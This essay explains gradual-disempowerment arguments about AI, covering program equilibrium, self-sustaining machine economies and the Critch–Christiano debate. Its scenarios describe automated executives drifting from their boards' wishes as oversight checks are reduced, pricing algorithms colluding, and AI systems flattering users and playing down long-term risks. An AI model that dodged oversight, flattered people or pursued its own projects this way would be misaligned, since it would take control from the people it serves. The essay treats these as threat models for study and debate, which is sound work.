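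Suppose both players submit this program: "Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect." Both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects, so the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is in program equilibrium. If the programs couldn't read each other's code, a player who cares only about her own payoff would defect in a single-round game.

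This program is very fragile, since one extra space in the code ends the cooperation. In 2019 Critch described more flexible programs that search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Each program's choice depends on the other's, but they can still cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, if a system can prove "a proof of this statement would make it true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, a proof therefore exists. Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length, so Critch used a generalised version of the theorem.

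A person has no code to submit, so Critch and Krueger propose a human-compatible equilibrium between a person H, a program P that models how she decides, and a machine's program Q. P and Q must be in program equilibrium, and P's play against Q must be an excellent predictor of H's play against Q. The arrangement's stability therefore depends on how accurately P models H. The Hanabi experiments showed that a model of human behavior can learn people's common habits but lose the rare ones, which might matter most in an unusual negotiation.

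Critch and Krueger look for economic and social roles in which there is little or no incentive to replace people with machines. Their simplest example is a game that pays a player only if she is human, and they ask whether any other kind of example exists. Customers who prefer people could also weaken the incentive to replace them. Suppose a person brings in $100 an hour and costs $40, while a machine brings in $130 and costs $5. The firm earns $65 an hour more with the machine, so customers would have to pay more than $65 an hour extra for a human to make keeping the person more profitable. This amount rises whenever the machine gets better or cheaper, so a role that is secure today may not stay secure.

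### When two industries can sustain themselves

A self-sustaining machine economy is a network of automated firms that produces everything it needs and can continue without human labour or customers. Economists' input-output models can test the production side of this definition. Imagine an economy with two industries. Making one unit of machines uses up 0.3 units of machines, through wear, and 0.4 units of energy. Making one unit of energy uses up 0.2 units of machines and 0.3 units of energy. If each industry makes 100 units a year, the accounts look like this:

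| | Machines | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 100 |
| Used to make machines | 30 | 40 |
| Used to make energy | 20 | 30 |
| Surplus | 50 | 30 |

More generally, if the industries make m units of machines and e units of energy, the surpluses are

> machines: 0.7m − 0.2e
>
> energy: 0.7e − 0.4m.

The machine surplus is positive if e is less than 3.5 times m, and the energy surplus is positive if e is more than about 0.57 times m. Some mix satisfies both conditions because

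> 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.41, which is greater than zero.

If a unit of machines took 2.5 units of energy to make instead of 0.4, the result would be −0.01. No mix would then leave a surplus in both industries, and they would run down without outside supplies.

These industries can also increase output by about 72 per cent a year if they put the whole surplus back into production and make about 1.41 units of energy for every unit of machines. The calculation does not require anyone to buy a finished product.

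Suppose that each unit of machines also takes 0.1 hours of work that only people can do, and each unit of energy takes 0.05 hours. Making 100 units of each then takes 15 hours of human work. The calculation still gives 0.41 because it counts only machines and energy, but output falls to zero if people stop working.

A small amount of necessary work can therefore give people a lot of bargaining power. The industries would be better off giving up almost the entire surplus of 50 units of machines and 30 of energy than shutting down. The workers could demand that much only if they acted together, since otherwise they would underbid each other.

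Human work also limits growth. If people can supply only 1,500 hours and the industries produce equal amounts, each can make at most 10,000 units. Cutting the hours per unit by 99 per cent raises this limit a hundredfold, but only cutting them to zero removes it. Firms that have automated everything else therefore have a strong reason to automate the remaining work. Critch and Krueger's fourth step requires firms to succeed in automating the production of every essential input, including repairs, mining and the manufacture of computer chips.

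### Without workers, customers or owners

An economy could do without people as workers, customers or owners, or only some of these. In the example without human work, people could still own both industries and consume the surplus every year, so they might be rich despite having no jobs. The industries might instead use the surplus to expand and sell nothing to people, while human shareholders kept the right to take money out. People would lose that right only if the firms owned themselves, AI systems owned the firms, or the legal owners could no longer get their instructions carried out.

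| The economy runs without | Where the surplus can go | Influence people may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | People who own firms or receive public support | Spending, ownership and law |
| Human workers and customers | Expansion and trade between firms | Ownership and law |
| Human workers, customers and effective owners | Whatever the machines pursue | Law, if governments can still enforce it |

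In the production web scenario, workers disappear early, but boards and shareholders nominally remain until almost the end. Critch and Krueger's argument about lost leverage applies to people as workers and customers, but gives no reason why owners would lose control. The best-known objection starts from this gap.

### Why would a firm turn against its shareholders?

In the discussion of Critch's story, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), asked at what point, and through which decisions, firms would lose the goal of benefiting their shareholders. He argued that a firm with that goal would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders' benefit. If they were running out of food or clean water, the firm would work to secure those.

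Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board regularly. The checks slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them, even when the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but they fail to agree on it, perhaps partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. The boards collectively lose control, even though each one approved every step.

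Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a clear case of misalignment. In his view, the story still depends on the familiar problem of making one AI system serve one user. The disagreement is partly about words, since both agree that such a system would be dangerous. The practical question is whether researchers should try to build systems that need fewer checks or find ways for companies to agree to keep the checks.

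They also disagree about how much companies gain by neglecting people. Christiano argued that even a small advantage in reinvestment takes a very long time to matter. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of her income and one owner reinvests only 95 per cent. He estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the fall is even smaller, about 31 per cent. Her wealth grows by a factor of

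> 10,000^(s/0.99),

where s is the share she reinvests. Owners who consume more of their income lose far more of their share:

| Share of income reinvested | Growth in owner's wealth | What remains of the original share |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | about 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |
| 10% | about 2.5-fold | 0.03% |

This supports Christiano's point that people could live very well on 5 per cent of a vast income without falling far behind. But an owner who spends half her income ends up 105 times richer with almost no influence over the economy. The calculation also assumes that everyone earns the same return, that property rights hold, and that people own something at the start. Christiano pointed out that taxes already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this effect would take away. He saw war and insecure property as greater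 dangers.

Critch thought the cost of keeping humans might be tiny in the long run but still matter in an early race. He also argued that automated firms would cooperate more easily on simple aims, such as raising production, than on complex ones, such as protecting human values. Christiano asked for a concrete example of this, since an American producer that gave its inventions to Chinese rivals would lose out. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But that is an ordinary business deal and need not harm either firm's shareholders. Price collusion by algorithms is a better example of machines cooperating at the expense of outsiders, but the owners receive the extra profit, so it doesn't support the claim that machines will cooperate against their owners.

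### Could aligned assistants help people to stop it?

Another critic in the same discussion argued that governments would step in. Major powers regulate companies and fight wars for reasons much less serious than extinction. If AI systems gave political leaders honest advice, the leaders would learn of the danger in time, and only a handful of governments would need to agree. The critic compared this to how nuclear powers have avoided destroying each other.

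*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* similarly argues that the leaders of a few states and AI companies would be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where stable cooperation is possible, and that truthful AI could help them achieve it. If the automated chief executives bargain well, they could also propose an agreement to their boards.

Critch answers that no single step may look serious enough to trigger an agreement. In his example, two societies want to preserve human values. A group within one favours efficiency above everything else and makes that society more productive. The other society copies its methods to keep up. Each change is too small for the leaders to call a meeting about, but over the years the changes add up until the people who want to preserve human values have lost control in both societies.

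This reply is most convincing if governments act only in an obvious emergency. An honest adviser could warn about the total effect of many small steps, so Critch also has to assume that leaders don't ask, don't believe the answer or can't act on it. None of these is far-fetched, but the argument also needs an explanation of why they would persist for decades in every major country, even as the warnings became more urgent.

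### Comparative advantage and physical work

According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, people can still gain from trade with machines that are better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 parts or check 20 contracts in an hour, while a person can make one part or check one contract. Parts sell for $1 each. Each hour the machine spends on contracts costs the firm $100 in lost parts, or $5 per contract. If the firm pays a person between $1 and $5 to check a contract, both gain, because the person could earn only $1 in that hour by making parts.

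But this wage depends on machines being scarce. If firms can build more of them until an hour of machine time costs only $2 in energy and wear, a contract check costs 10 cents. A person can then earn at most 10 cents an hour from it. Comparative advantage implies that some trade is possible, but not that it pays enough to live on. Competition for land and energy could also raise the price of food and housing while wages fall.

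A stronger objection for now is that machines depend on physical work. Software needs buildings, power stations, chips and repairs, all of which involve people. As the input-output example shows, machines still depend on people if there is even one essential task that only people can do.

The trials published by 2026 don't come close to removing this dependence. Even in Anthropic's Project Deal and Project Vend, people handled all the goods, which came from ordinary supply chains. There seems to be no published example of a production chain that runs from raw materials to finished machines without people.

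That makes a self-sustaining machine economy look distant, but doesn't show it's impossible. Machines might also stop depending on people for some tasks before others. For example, a chip factory could run for months with nobody on the production floor and still need a few specialists when a machine breaks. The calculation above would count those specialists as essential until a machine could replace them.

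### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the argument that doesn't require a self-sustaining machine economy. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI takes over the work, most people lose wages and have less to spend.

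Competition pushes firms to automate, and AI systems are much easier to copy than trained workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers face taxes and safety rules for human workers that mostly don't apply to AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would leave fewer skilled workers and give firms another reason to automate.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking part of the economy but may be well off, perhaps through investments or a basic income. The owner who becomes 105 times richer while keeping 1 per cent of her share is an example. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy.

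Losses of human influence in one area can speed up losses in another. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens than one funded by taxes on their work. Automated companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and more favorable laws can then make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

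The most detailed criticism is about who receives the money. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that if human wages disappear and AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to capital owners, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies could drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could also tax the wages at more than 50 per cent. The paper argues that without misaligned AI, the likely result is extreme inequality, with a small group of people still in charge. It rates extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment as about ten times as likely as everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment.

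This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is less reassuring for anyone who owns no capital. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that competition could take power from most people without anyone seizing it, and also describes how its own objection could fail. Around twenty leading AI companies might compete by selling systems that flatter people and play down long-term risks. Customers who like these systems could come to believe that it's fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects. People who disagreed would keep some wealth, but they would build fewer AI companies and so lose influence.

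Another of its objections is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Society could wait until it understands the problem better and then use more capable AI to help solve it. That depends on people keeping the skills and political power to respond. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* cites a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that describes how people could lose this ability. Their inefficiency leads them to delegate more to AI, their own abilities then decline, and resistance becomes harder.

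*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough for voters and customers to correct mistakes. If that assumption is too generous, AI has less good government to destroy, but solutions that depend on those corrections are also less likely to work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If progress stopped while some essential work still needed people, they would keep some of their leverage.

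### Does research on machine cooperation make this more likely?

In the 2021 discussion, Critch said that the problem is people's failure to cooperate on keeping AI safe. He rejected the idea that his low score for multi-agent learning meant he considered cooperation itself dangerous. In the 2020 essay, he wrote that cooperation between separately trained agents could prevent conflicts between AI fleets that would harm people nearby.

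In one scenario from the 2021 discussion, two states let AI systems make automatic military commitments, and a war begins too quickly for their leaders to intervene. If the systems could negotiate a truce, people would benefit even if they couldn't follow the negotiation. But pricing programs that collude may rely on a similar skill, so research that improves it could also help machines exclude people. Nobody seems to have estimated whether the benefit or the harm would be larger.

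Research aimed at including people has a similar problem. Critch and Krueger warn that work on human-compatible equilibria could also help someone build networks of AI systems that deal very reliably with each other and badly with people.

Critics have questioned whether this research matters much. Christiano doubted that multi-agent learning was among the best ways to improve coordination. Another participant argued that capable, aligned AI systems could later do the technical work themselves, and that agreements between the people developing AI are more urgent. Critch thought it unsafe to build systems that fit badly into society and hope that they would redesign themselves. He also expected multi-agent learning to keep growing, and predicted that it would not be neglected at all by 2030. If so, machines will probably get better at cooperating with each other whatever any one researcher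 does. An extra researcher may then have more influence on whether the same methods work when one partner is a person.
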